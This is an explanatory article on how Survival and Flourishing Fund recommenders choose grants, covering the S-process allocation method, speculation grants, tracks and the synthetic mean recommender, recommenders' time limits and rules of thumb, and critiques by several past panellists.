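# What Survival and Flourishing Fund recommenders have written about choosing grants

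## What a recommender does and who has written about it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants for work on humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype, and most of its recent grants have gone to organisations that work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Other donors have joined some rounds. In the second half of 2021, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation together gave $750,000 and Tallinn gave $8.86 million, according to SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Adding the 2025 round to the round totals in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives about $146 million since late 2019.

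For each round the funders invite between four and twelve "recommenders", who evaluate the applications and each direct a share of the money. They use what SFF calls the S-process ("S" for simulation), which combines scoring, discussion and simulated allocation. According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn developed it with four others, including the AI researcher Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong. SFF's announcements list how much each organisation got but give no reasons. Readers have to look for the reasons in the work of the few recommenders who have written about the job, chiefly Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who sat on panels in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

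### One round from the recommender's chair

A round begins with invitations to potential recommenders. When Mowshowitz first served, in the second half of 2021, Tallinn listed people likely to do the job well and chose from the list partly at random and partly by rule of thumb, to get a mix of outlooks and of new and experienced recommenders. The six who accepted looked through the applications, declared their conflicts of interest, and voted on them at the first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not otherwise join the discussion or fund it.

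Such a recusal need not deny an applicant funding, because someone else on the panel can support it. The figures in SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) are consistent with this. Two of that year's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Their own sub-panel of six gave MIRI $46,000, while one that included neither of them gave it $1.56 million. But Mowshowitz believed that his own recusal in 2021 cost Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, a fair amount of money.

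After the conflicts stage, each recommender scores every applicant by entering a value curve, which states how much good each further dollar would do there. In 2021 three numbers set the curve's shape, but by 2024 recommenders could draw it more freely. The 2021 list also included an imaginary applicant named "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round. After entering these first scores, the recommenders read further, call some applicants, and meet. In 2021 they voted on which discussions would be most valuable, and software showed them where their scores diverged. They kept revising their curves until the scores locked late in the last scheduled meeting.

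The rules for 2026 keep that deadline. According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, recommenders must also at least skim every application that has passed the entry filter, but they need not evaluate each one fully.

The funders decide how much money each recommender directs, using their own curves to show how much good they expect from each additional dollar in that recommender's hands. In the 2021 round, the largest budget was about twice the smallest, or three times if one counts money that recommenders sent back through "hold". Recommenders therefore had to write curves that would make sense whether their share turned out large or small. Funders may also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the panel never endorsed. The published list is thus the panel's advice after the funders have weighted and sometimes corrected it, so the recommenders may not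 be solely responsible for a particular grant.

### Why one champion is enough

Once the curves and budgets are fixed, the software hands out the money. Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that each recommender in turn gives $1,000 to the applicant they value most at that moment, taking into account what everyone has already given, and that this repeats until the budgets run out.

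In a simple example of this effect, Ana, Ben and Cai each direct $60,000, and three organisations have applied. For simplicity, each dollar is worth the same to an organisation until it has all the money it can use, and further dollars are worth nothing.

| Applicant | Can use | Ana's value per dollar | Ben's | Cai's | Average | Gets, by turns | Would get, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
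| Aster | $100,000 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7.3 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Birch | $100,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Cedar | $60,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | $60,000 | $0 |

For the first fifty turns, Ana and Ben both pay Aster while Cai pays Cedar. Aster then has its $100,000, so Ana and Ben each spend their last $10,000 on Birch, while Cai keeps paying Cedar. Cedar ends up with all the money it could use, although Ana and Ben thought it worthless. Birch, which all three were willing to fund but nobody put first, gets a fifth of what it could use. If Ana and Ben had thought Cedar harmful, the result would have been the same unless they talked Cai out of funding it. Taking turns also splits the cost of a shared favourite. Without Ben, Ana would have put her whole $60,000 into Aster and had nothing left for Birch.

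Mowshowitz concludes that "everyone's top priorities always get funded" and that an applicant mostly needs a champion, a recommender keen enough to fund it whatever the others think. SFF's organisers intend this, and they warn in a note attached to their lists that the grants do not represent the panel's average opinion.

The organisers have changed how they treat dissent. SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains that in the first half of 2021 any recommender could keep a grant off the endorsed list, though the funder could still pay it. By 2025 such a grant stayed on the list, with one asterisk if one recommender wished to disown it publicly and two if more did. For example, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, has two asterisks beside a recommendation of $667,000.

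### What had changed by 2024

Between Mowshowitz's first round and his second, SFF added a screening step before the panel. Applications now go first to "speculators", people with a budget for fast grants. A speculation grant can arrive within weeks, months before the round ends. In 2024, a grant of at least $10,000 from a speculator also guaranteed that the recommenders would consider the applicant. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 speculators had some $20 million between them in February 2025, up from $4 million at the start.

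The scheme rewards speculators for anticipating which grants the panel will value. In SFF's example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 spends $50,000 of it on an institute. At the end of the next round, SFF uses the recommenders' value curves to price that grant against the best dollar of the round, and arrives at $33,000. Tallinn has set aside enough to refill speculators' budgets at three times the price of their grants, so the speculator's budget gains 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and rises to $249,000. The budget is a spreadsheet entry that governs how many grants the speculator may recommend, and the money never belongs to them.

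A speculator who wants a bigger budget therefore has reason to pick what the recommenders will like, so the gate partly reproduces the panel's taste and is not an independent check on it. Seven of the 18 speculators whom SFF names have also been recommenders in the rounds listed below, though SFF excludes a recommender's own scores when it values that person's speculation grants.

A fast grant counts towards the round's recommendation, and the applicant keeps whichever sum is larger. Speculators can badly misjudge what the panel will recommend. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $260,000 from speculators before the 2024 round, in which the recommenders put its grant at $53,000. In 2025 it received $235,000 from speculators, and the recommenders put its grant at $85,000.

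Mowshowitz, who is also a speculator, calls the speculation grant requirement a strong quality filter and partly credits it for the better applications he saw in 2024. Recommenders could still consider applicants without a speculation grant. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists no speculation grant for nine of its 80 organisations, which together received about $2 million, none of it from the main sub-panel.

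That round was also the first with separate sub-panels, which SFF calls tracks. Six recommenders sat on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track, and three on a Freedom Track. The Fairness Track focuses on using AI to empower the disempowered, and the Freedom Track on individual liberty and the danger that AI will concentrate authority. Each track had its own budget and meetings, but all three received every eligible application.

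The last addition was a thirteenth, artificial recommender, the "synthetic mean recommender", which allocates its own budget using the equal-weighted average of all twelve panellists' value curves. In the toy case it would give nothing to Cedar and fund Aster and Birch, so it partly makes up for the neglect of organisations that all the panellists like but none strongly favours. It allocated $1.69 million in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the money each time. It also changed the panellists' work a little. Mowshowitz scored even the applicants he did not intend to fund, because his scores now affected the average.

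### Who has served, and who has written

SFF publishes a recommender's name only if that person agrees. The table lists the published names for four rounds and the amount SFF expected to distribute in each. It has a note beside each recommender who has described their work.

| Round | Total | Named recommenders | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $9.76 million | Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka, Ben Hoskin, Adam Marblestone | 2 of 6 |
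| 2021, second half | $9.61 million | Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz (account of more than 10,000 words) | 3 of 6 |
| 2024 | $19.86 million | Main: Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd (brief account), Deger Turan. Freedom: Zvi Mowshowitz (account of about 3,000 words, and a long list of charities), Nell Watson. Fairness: Irene Solaiman | 6 of 12 |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | Main: Malo Bourgon, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Nate Soares. Freedom: Zvi Mowshowitz (long list of charities), Nell Watson. Fairness: Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Irene Solaiman | 3 of 12 |

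These panels had 36 seats. Seventeen named people filled 22 of them, some serving more than once, and anonymous recommenders filled the other 14. The totals for 2024 and 2025 exceeded SFF's forecasts of $5–15 million and $10–20 million, respectively. The 2025 total includes $9.7 million in matching pledges, which organisations receive only if they raise money elsewhere.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund forecast that it would distribute $20–40 million in 2026, twice its forecast for 2025. Of this, $14–28 million was for the three tracks, and the rest was for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", each with its own recommenders. SFF expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November. No list of recommendations appeared in web searches in early December 2026, though SFF may have published one. As of April, the plan did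 not name any recommenders.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the application form automatically submits a request for a speculation grant, but applicants don't automatically receive one. Granted AI, a website that collects funding opportunities, incorrectly says that over 95% of applicants do. The fund wrote that over 95% of the applications *evaluated* in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Since a speculation grant is the normal way to get an evaluation, that percentage would be high even if speculators turned down most applicants.

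### How far one witness can be trusted

Mowshowitz held three of the 36 seats and has provided most of the published detail. When he wrote in 2021, he had deep disagreements with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and he said most of his fellow panellists thought largely in its terms. His reports of how they reasoned come from a friendly critic, who praised their effort and good faith.

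Mowshowitz saw less of the later rounds. In 2024 he sat on the Freedom Track and could compare notes with only two other recommenders, while the Main Track directed $11.8 million of that round's money. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sat on the Main Track, and his short account is the main one to weigh against Mowshowitz's. Mowshowitz also has a stake in the fund's grants as an applicant. The 2024 list includes $33,000 from the Freedom Track for Balsa Policy Institute, the think tank he founded. The conflict rule he described in 2021 would have kept him from directing that money.

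Both men agreed to have their names published and then wrote about the work. Most recommenders in the table do not appear to have written at comparable length, though SFF allows it. Recommenders may publish their own first and final scores if they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of anonymous colleagues. Those who found the work dull or regretted their choices had less reason to write.

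The charity lists of 2024 and 2025 are more clearly biased because Mowshowitz deliberately left out negative verdicts. He called the first "a purely positive post" and invited organisations to tell him if they did not want to appear. A reader therefore cannot tell whether he thought poorly of a missing organisation, had too little to say about it, or left it out at its own request. There is no 2026 edition because he had no time to update the list, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, offers a shorter outlook instead. His frankest published judgments of applicants he did not want to fund therefore date from 2021, when the panel was half the size and he thought it had more money than good places to give it.

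## How recommenders divided their time among the applications

In the second half of 2021 the panel met four times, for hours at a time. Between meetings Mowshowitz read applications, did his own research, talked with other recommenders one to one, and met some of the applicants. He thought the panel wasted very little time, though the first meeting could have been shorter. He also thought the panel had far too little time for a decision about $9.6 million.

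Every recommender made a first pass over the whole list, and parts of it went quickly. SFF had deliberately made it easy to apply. One applicant wanted to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing. Mowshowitz supported the idea, but it had nothing to do with humanity's long-term survival. When an application had no chance, he was glad if it was obviously bad, because he could dismiss it faster.

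After the first pass, the recommenders investigated only some of the organisations. Usually one person did this work and didn't spend very many hours on it. The recommenders relied on their existing impressions of the rest. Mowshowitz wrote that a number of applicants got six- or seven-figure grants "with remarkably little backing those decisions up".

One applicant he wrote about was Ought, a research organisation building research tools on the language model GPT-3. He first suspected that it did more harm than good, but dropped his opposition after hearing enough disagreement. He was still confused about what Ought was doing, but stopped looking into it to save time because he was sure he would never be keen enough to fund it himself.

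He wanted to fund ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a nuclear war, but he could not tell whether its food technologies would work. He asked a few people better placed to judge, but they did not know either, so he relied on his general sense that ALLFED was trying the right sort of thing. He admits that he should have tried harder. After the round, he spent several hours on the phone with ALLFED, mostly discussing how to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Nobody on the panel had time to check every large applicant's main numbers that carefully.

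A short call could be enough to decide on an application when the recommender knew what to ask. The Charter Cities Institute promotes new cities with their own rules, and Mowshowitz wanted to know whether those cities would allow challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The institute told him frankly that it was not working on that.

The job was also simpler in 2021 because recommenders had more money to give away than good places to put it. They mostly had to decide whether an applicant was good enough, and didn't need to compare it with the other good ones. Mowshowitz even looked for more applicants. He brought in Emergent Ventures India, part of a grant programme that the economist Tyler Cowen runs. He also asked the economist Robin Hanson for prediction-market projects, but Hanson had none ready to start. SFF's 2026 rules still let recommenders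 solicit applications.

Mowshowitz wrote that he could not practically have doubled the hours he put in, and guessed that most of the other recommenders could not have either. Someone could have paid him enough to free up the time, or even to quit his job, but that would have been expensive.

### The longer lists of 2024 and 2025

By 2024 the list had more than doubled, to well over 100 applications, but the recommenders had no more time than before. Mowshowitz describes three or four three-hour meetings and compares the work between meetings to blitz chess. He assumes that nearly everyone spent much more time than they had signed up for.

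For most applications, he read the text once, opened some of the links and documents, decided that the applicant was very unlikely to reach his bar, and scored the application accordingly. He looked into the others in stages, first emailing people who might know the work and then, for some, having a phone call. Even in the best case, he mostly had 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with an applicant, and he could seldom spend longer than that on the rest of the evaluation, apart from group discussions.

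Money was now scarce, so Mowshowitz changed how he decided when to stop investigating an applicant. He already had more applicants in what he calls the "shut up and take my money" class than he could fund, so he gave little further time to any applicant that did not quickly show a reason to join them. This is a reasonable use of limited time if good projects look good early, but it disadvantages projects whose merits take an hour to see. Mowshowitz apologised to the applicants he might have funded had he been able to investigate further.

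Time was also short the next year. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) reports that he worked well beyond the required hours in both rounds but still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he relied on rules of thumb. He tells donors considering a large gift to assume that he did not give any organisation on his list the attention it deserved, unless he already knew it from elsewhere. He often gave a low confidence rating only because he ran out of time.

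These are one person's hours, and others may have worked differently. But SFF itself requires only a skim of each eligible application in 2026 because, it says, "Recommender time is a finite resource".

### Hours and dollars

For example, a recommender who spent 15 minutes on each of 120 applications would need 30 hours for the first pass. Four three-hour meetings would add 12 hours, and ten 45-minute calls would add 7.5. The total of 49.5 hours is more than a normal working week, and it doesn't include emailing referees, reading papers or checking budgets. Spending another 15 minutes on each application would add 30 hours.

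The table shows how much money each recommender directed on average, based on the track totals SFF published for 2024 and 2025.

| Track | Recommenders | 2024 total | 2024 average | 2025 total | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $11.78 million | $1.96 million | $14.97 million | $2.50 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $3.29 million | $1.10 million | $13.99 million | $4.66 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2.26 million | $0.75 million | $1.80 million | $0.60 million |

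The average budget of a Freedom Track recommender in 2024 was close to Mowshowitz's estimate that something like $1 million depended on his decisions alone. A recommender who worked 49.5 hours would direct about $22,000 per hour with that budget, and about $40,000 per hour with the Main Track average.

On the Freedom Track, the average quadrupled in a year while the number of people stayed the same. Across all the tracks, the number of recommendations of $1 million or more to a single organisation rose from three in 2024 to eight in 2025.

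The sums grew again in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published its recommendations for that year's three tracks and expects to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its forecast. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. If twelve recommenders served, as SFF had planned, the average was roughly $5 million per recommender.

### Why a quick score still counted

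In 2021 Mowshowitz wondered how much care to give applicants he would never fund, and whether to bother giving them anything but zero. After SFF added the synthetic mean recommender, a hasty zero lowered the average as much as a carefully considered one.

For a few applicants, the entire recommendation came from the average, or synthetic mean. On SFF's 2024 list, History Lab, Pour Demain and The Future Society got $27,000, $70,000 and $97,000 respectively from the synthetic mean and nothing from any of the three tracks. In 2025 it supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. So panellists' scores for applicants they did not expect to fund, which they had least reason to think about, could affect how hundreds of thousands of dollars were allocated.

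### Sharing the work

At their first meeting in 2021, the six recommenders discussed who was interested in investigating which organisations. One recommender could then make a phone call and share what they learned with the other five. In 2024, Mowshowitz found it hard to divide the work properly with only two colleagues on his track to help cover the whole list.

If twelve people with the same 30 hours of reading time each split 120 applications evenly, each person reads ten and can spend three hours on each. Six people would have 90 minutes per application, three would have 45, and one person reading the whole list would have 15. No real panel could divide the work this evenly, since everyone has to enter scores across the whole list, but a group of three has much less to gain from sharing than a group of twelve.

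The tracks did not make up for this, because recommenders did not read only the applications on their own track's theme. The organisers told Mowshowitz to give freedom some weight but not to ignore everything else, and he found few applications with a strong freedom case, so he looked at all the applications. In 2025 applicants could flag themselves for a track, and SFF reports that recommenders crossed the boundaries "substantially". Applications that targeted freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources. The Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of that went to applications that had not targeted freedom.

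Oliver Habryka, a recommender in both 2021 rounds, called it "insane" to want every recommender to read every application. He was speaking in 2026 with Austin Chen, whose charity platform Manifund has applied to SFF. Habryka would let recommenders specialise, so that someone who cannot judge biodefence projects could skip them.

Habryka somewhat overstates the burden, since the written rule requires only a skim. He is right that a skim by someone who knows nothing about biodefence is worth little, and under the synthetic mean it could do some damage. But he does not address in that conversation one reason for wide reading, which is that under SFF's allocation method an applicant needs only one champion. An applicant is more likely to find one among twelve readers than among two specialists, who may well share the assumptions of their field. Specialisation would probably improve the average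 judgment but lose some of the unusual grants that the S-process exists to make. It would also require the software to distinguish "no opinion" from "worth nothing" when it computes the average.

### Research staff, full-time evaluators and AI

Mowshowitz's own proposed remedy in 2021 was to hire staff to help the recommenders. Someone had already suggested that other people do preliminary investigations before the recommenders start, but he wanted the staff to do more. They would look into every applicant in advance and later investigate those in line for large grants more thoroughly. They would put the key facts into a consistent form, summarise papers, compile histories, check claims, and answer the recommenders' questions, contacting the applicant where necessary. They would also read the recommenders' notes and scores and point out anything that looked wrong.

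Hiring an assistant would cost little compared with the size of the grants. If an assistant charged $100 an hour and worked 100 hours for one recommender on the 2024 Freedom Track, the total would be $10,000, a little under 1% of the $1.1 million that each recommender on that track directed on average. The assistant would be worth the cost if their help made that money do 1% more good.

Mowshowitz worried that staff would pull the panel even further towards whatever staff can evaluate. An assistant can confirm that a think tank published twelve reports, but would struggle to judge whether a strange piece of mathematics might matter in ten years. A recommender who receives more evidence about the think tank may start to prefer it. Mowshowitz hoped that the benefit of deeper investigation would outweigh this problem. He also doubted that assistants would save time, because they had rarely saved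 him more time than he spent directing them. He attributed this partly to his own lack of skill at hiring and managing them.

He also wrote that a remotely complete look at all the reasonable applicants would have required the recommenders to work full-time, and that perhaps they should have, though it would have cost much more. Habryka objects to full-time evaluators. He told Chen that grantmaking does not benefit from specialists, because people who only make grants stop having the experiences that would inform their judgment. He would accept a team in place of a single recommender, which would add hours without asking anyone to give up their other work.

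A speculator now usually looks at an SFF application before the panel does, which spares recommenders the clearly unsuitable ones. But the speculator decides whether to make a fast grant, which is a narrower job than preparing a file for the recommenders. Mowshowitz's account of 2024 mentions no research staff, and he did the reading, emailing and phoning himself.

He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and writes that it helped, "but it only helps so much". He does not explain what he used it for. That was a 2024 model, and newer models do well at much of his 2021 wish list, such as summarising papers, standardising applications and catching odd entries. It is less clear that they can replace a frank conversation with someone who has worked with the applicant.

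AI may also have had a more formal role. Habryka told Chen that "an AI recommender" had been in every round, though Chen warns that an AI edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant. If there was one in 2024 or 2025, it does not seem to have had its own budget, because in both years the amounts SFF lists for the three tracks and the synthetic mean add up, within rounding, to the total recommended.

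By November 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, which develops the evaluation software, was hiring people to extend it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was advertising improvements to its tools and procedures. By then Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, had launched a funding platform called Lightcone Commons and completed a first round. The platform's evaluators are supposed to scout for new opportunities as well as vet applications, which Mowshowitz had time to do in 2021, when the Fund's list of applications was less than half as long.

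## The rules of thumb recommenders used to judge applicants

Recommenders had so little time per application that they judged most applicants by quick rules. Which rules made sense depended on how much money they had to give, and in 2021 they had plenty. Mowshowitz believed that any one of the six recommenders would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million if they had been distributing it alone. Together, the six gave away nearly all of it because they liked different organisations.

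He blamed the surplus mainly on cryptocurrency, which had made many donors in these circles rich. He guessed that the well-known organisations he would gladly have funded had not applied because they did not need the money. Donors were short of existing charities of the kind they were used to funding, though they could still have found expensive things worth buying, such as whole companies to run for the public good.

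Suppose a recommender has $1 million, and each applicant can use $100,000. If only eight applicants are better than keeping the money for a later round, the recommender funds all eight and doesn't need to rank them. If 25 are better, the recommender can fund only ten and has to rank them. The 2021 panel was close to the first situation, and later panels were in the second.

### Eight questions and a pass mark

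Mowshowitz describes the panel's default way of judging an application in 2021 as a series of questions, roughly as follows:

1. Which cause does this belong to, and do I care about it?
2. What exactly do these people say they will do, and would it achieve anything?
3. Will they really try to do it, and can we trust them?
4. Are they able to do it? Do they have a track record, and do we know them?
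5. Could it backfire?
6. Does anything about them make us uncomfortable, and are we willing to be associated with them?
7. How much do they want, and how much could they use?
8. Do strategy or politics affect how much we should give?

Recommenders mostly used the first six questions to rule applicants out. An applicant who got past them could expect some money, and the last two questions affected the amount. Having a recommender who was excited about the project helped, but one who thought a grant was better than doing nothing was usually enough. An organisation that could use a lot of money could even get more than one that a recommender loved.

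This was a sensible way to spend a surplus, because a recommender loses little by funding a merely decent project if the money would otherwise sit idle. But none of the eight questions is about how much good a project would do if everything went well, so the panel had little reason to prefer a project that would probably fail but could do enormous good to a safe one that would do a little. Mowshowitz thought that in practice the panel tended to prefer the safe one. A vague remark that someone had concerns about an applicant's competence could seriously damage the applicant's chances, and people who had tried a few ambitious things and failed looked worse than people with a string of small, concrete results. He saw the same problem in academic funding.

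The eight questions are his own reconstruction of how six people behaved, but he did not exempt himself from the description.

### Ten ways to get more money

Mowshowitz also published ten things that would raise an applicant's chances. He warned that they were not what he, or anyone else, would prefer organisations to do. He published them because secrecy would favour insiders, who could find out how the process worked anyway.

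| Advice to applicants | Why it helped in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Apply at all | Applying cost little and grants were large. One group applied almost certain that it would fail, did fail, and in his view had still made a good bet. |
| Ask for lots of money | Recommenders anchored on the figure, and the formula rewarded a large one. |
| Make a credible case for spending it | Recommenders needed some justification for entering a large figure. |
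| Be legible and fit a familiar cause | Recommenders readily accepted standard claims of impact, such as writing AI policy papers. |
| Look competent | Busy recommenders relied on general impressions of who could get things done. |
| Look committed to the cause | Recommenders worried that an organisation would drift into other work. |
| Know insiders, but without a clear conflict of interest | Acquaintance created trust, while too close a tie forced a recommender to withdraw. |
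| Avoid obvious potential harms | For a cheap project, "probably harmless" was often good enough. |
| Avoid associations that make people uncomfortable | Complaints about an applicant's past or contacts put recommenders off. |
| Don't be caught lying | Doubts about one applicant's calculations reduced a large grant. |

Some of this advice is harmless or good, but organisations that follow other parts of it are rewarded for becoming worse. An organisation that asks for and receives a large sum is under pressure to spend it, because unspent money weakens its next request. Mowshowitz compared this to departments in companies and governments that make sure to use up their budgets. The panel told a few grantees not to feel obliged to spend the money soon, but he had no idea whether that would help.

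He was also suspicious of what counted as legible. Gaining "influence" and regranting both counted, although it was often unclear what either would eventually achieve. He noted that the accepted list of good activities largely overlapped with those that increase effective altruism's influence.

He agreed that a funder needs some way to keep out bad actors, but said the panel's way of judging uncomfortable associations "wasn't exactly a robust justice system". SFF's management has since added restrictions of its own. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, the 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka complains that a recent policy permanently bars applicants for anything resembling advocacy of violence, even a joke by a fictional character. He thinks such rules have a chilling effect. If this critic's description of the policy is roughly right, the advice to avoid bad associations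 matters even more now than in 2021.

### What changed when money ran short

In 2024 Mowshowitz found "an embarrassment of riches". The applications were better, and almost every organisation wanted to expand. Several asked for more than an individual recommender's entire budget, and some of those asked for a large share of the whole round's funding. In 2025 there were even more good applicants, many growing beyond what SFF could support. Mowshowitz served a fourth time in 2026, when over 200 applications passed the entry filter. That round also had more money, but in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he would have been happy for his choices to get vastly more than the round had available.

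Being better than nothing was therefore no longer enough. An applicant had to be compelling almost at once to get much of his attention. He was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake. This could be someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or a major accomplishment or excellent work that he could verify, often personally.

Sarah Constantin, who has evaluated applications for SFF and for ACX Grants, the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme, looks for something similar. In *Some Ways I Think About Evaluating Grant Applications*, she favours projects that demonstrate rare skill, such as building a physical object or running a laboratory experiment. A capable person who has put a lot of effort into a project probably believes in it, and their opinion is worth listening to. She adds that AI assistance is making mathematics and software weaker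 evidence about the applicant, though the work itself may be just as useful.

**Talent pipelines.** The largest change Mowshowitz made to his priorities in 2024 was to mark down anything "meta", meaning work that supports other people's work, and any programme for recruiting and training talent. It seemed odd to him to pay for more people when money and time were already short for those doing the work directly. He also expected other recommenders to rate such programmes highly. He did the same in 2025, but gave the counterargument that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be able to sell their shares and donate large sums, so there would be money for the new people.

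Constantin used to share Mowshowitz's view but changed her mind. She once wondered why Laura Deming, a brilliant young scientist, had started an investment fund for research on ageing instead of doing the research herself. The answer was that nobody was paying for the research yet. Constantin also credits MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, with producing people who have done a lot of good work. But she thinks field-building matters most where there is very little of it, and she does not usually recommend grants to other general grantmakers because she would rather trust her own judgment than theirs. Her disagreement with Mowshowitz is partly about whether AI safety is still a young field.

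His second reason is weaker than his first, because if every recommender marked down training programmes in the expectation that others would support them, nobody would support them. His low scores also reduced what the synthetic mean recommender would give to programmes that others liked.

**Groups that others find hard to assess.** Mowshowitz deliberately favoured organisations whose value other donors would struggle to see. He admired the work of METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, but so did many donors outside the usual circles, and its budget was outgrowing SFF's. He preferred to give organisations like METR small sums as an endorsement and keep most of his money for groups with no other donors to turn to.

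In 2025 he added an argument from adverse selection. Someone has probably already funded any excellent opportunity that is easy to recognise, so opportunities that look excellent but still need money are disproportionately ones that other donors considered and declined. Suppose 100 projects look equally promising from outside, and half of them are good. Better-informed donors fund 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. Only 10 of the remaining 50 are good, so the next donor's chance of picking a good one falls from one in two to one in five. If the other donors had never heard of the projects, the chance would still be one in two.

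Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors and sat on SFF's Main Track in 2026, considers this problem extremely important. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) suggests asking the grantmakers who may know more, though they cannot always share their reasons.

**Salaries.** Other recommenders in 2024 looked closely at pay and expenses, reasoning that the money for one expensive project could fund two similar, cheaper ones. Mowshowitz worried more that charities pay too little to attract the best people or let them work at full productivity. People who work on AI risk could often earn far more at an AI company. He gave the example of Gwern, a writer who was living on so little money that his work suffered. Mowshowitz's argument is persuasive when the cheaper project would be worse. But when money is short, paying one organisation more means turning another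 away, and he does not say how he weighed the two.

**Speed.** In 2021 Mowshowitz was comfortable leaving money for a later round. By 2024 he thought donors should spend much more aggressively, because artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in every area) might arrive soon. Even if it did not, he expected governments and companies to settle soon on rules and technical approaches that would be hard to change.

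Stein-Perlman writes that almost all of his friends who know a lot about donating regret their older donations, and that a poorly informed donor who expects to learn more usually does better by waiting. This is compatible with the case for hurrying when a recommender already knows the field well, but the two conflict for a first-time recommender with 30 hours to spend, who has the same reasons to hurry and much less idea of where the money should go.

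### Todd's rule: find what the largest donor will not fund

Benjamin Todd, a Main Track recommender in 2024, writes in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. This is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which gave on the advice of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, and Todd advised looking for good organisations in those areas.

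By his classification, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, high school outreach, and the "rationality community", which includes LessWrong and MIRI. It had also stopped funding work on questions that would remain even if people could make AI do what they intend, such as whether digital minds can be sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth.

Other work received no money from Good Ventures, or less than it could use. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Good Ventures funded technical safety research, but probably too little, partly because it had difficulty hiring for that area. Nuclear security was not one of its official causes, and some organisations, including most of those working on the mathematical theory of agents,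 did not meet its standard for funding.

Todd guessed that many organisations in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. If the weakest project funded elsewhere does one unit of good per dollar, a project in these categories needed an expected 1.5 to 3 units to get SFF money. The best of those SFF turned away would then do more good per dollar than the weakest projects other donors fund. He gives no calculation for either figure, so both are best treated as his impressions after scoring the applications.

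SFF published a list of organisations that would have received more if the round had been $5 million or $10 million larger, which is some evidence that good projects were underfunded. Todd warns that the list is not very reliable, because recommenders put less effort into judging grants at that margin.

The adverse selection problem also affects Todd's rule, but more in some categories than others. A donor's absence is a warning if the donor examined the organisation and judged it too weak, but it is little evidence against the organisation if the donor left the whole field for reasons of politics or reputation. Todd rightly replies that Open Philanthropy can be wrong, but a recommender needs a better reason than that to overrule it after a half-hour phone call.

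Donors can also each wait for somebody else to pay. In 2024 Mowshowitz tried to give less weight than his colleagues to who else had agreed to fund an applicant and what SFF's fair share was. He later told donors that insisting on being the "funder of last resort" is a failure to cooperate, since it rewards organisations for putting their best projects in danger. Stein-Perlman agrees. Yet Mowshowitz also held back money from METR because others would support it, so he was following a version of Todd's rule. He conceded that a recommender still ends up caring about other donors, especially when major ones are leaving entire areas.

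Todd expected new donors, such as Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. He saw this as a reason to give immediately, while the gaps were still large. In summer 2026 there was still work that Good Ventures would not fund, according to Stein-Perlman's *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), an account of serving on that year's panel. He writes that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects that it avoids "for various reasons". He does not list those projects, so it is unclear how many of Todd's categories still apply.

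Stein-Perlman also thinks that SFF's recommenders take too little account of what Good Ventures already funds. The software does not draw their attention to it, and nobody trains them to consider it. Todd's rule evidently did not become standard practice on the panel. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, was one of the funders of the 2026 round, so a recommender looking for projects that Good Ventures will not support may now be spending his money on them.

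### Why the rules favoured insiders

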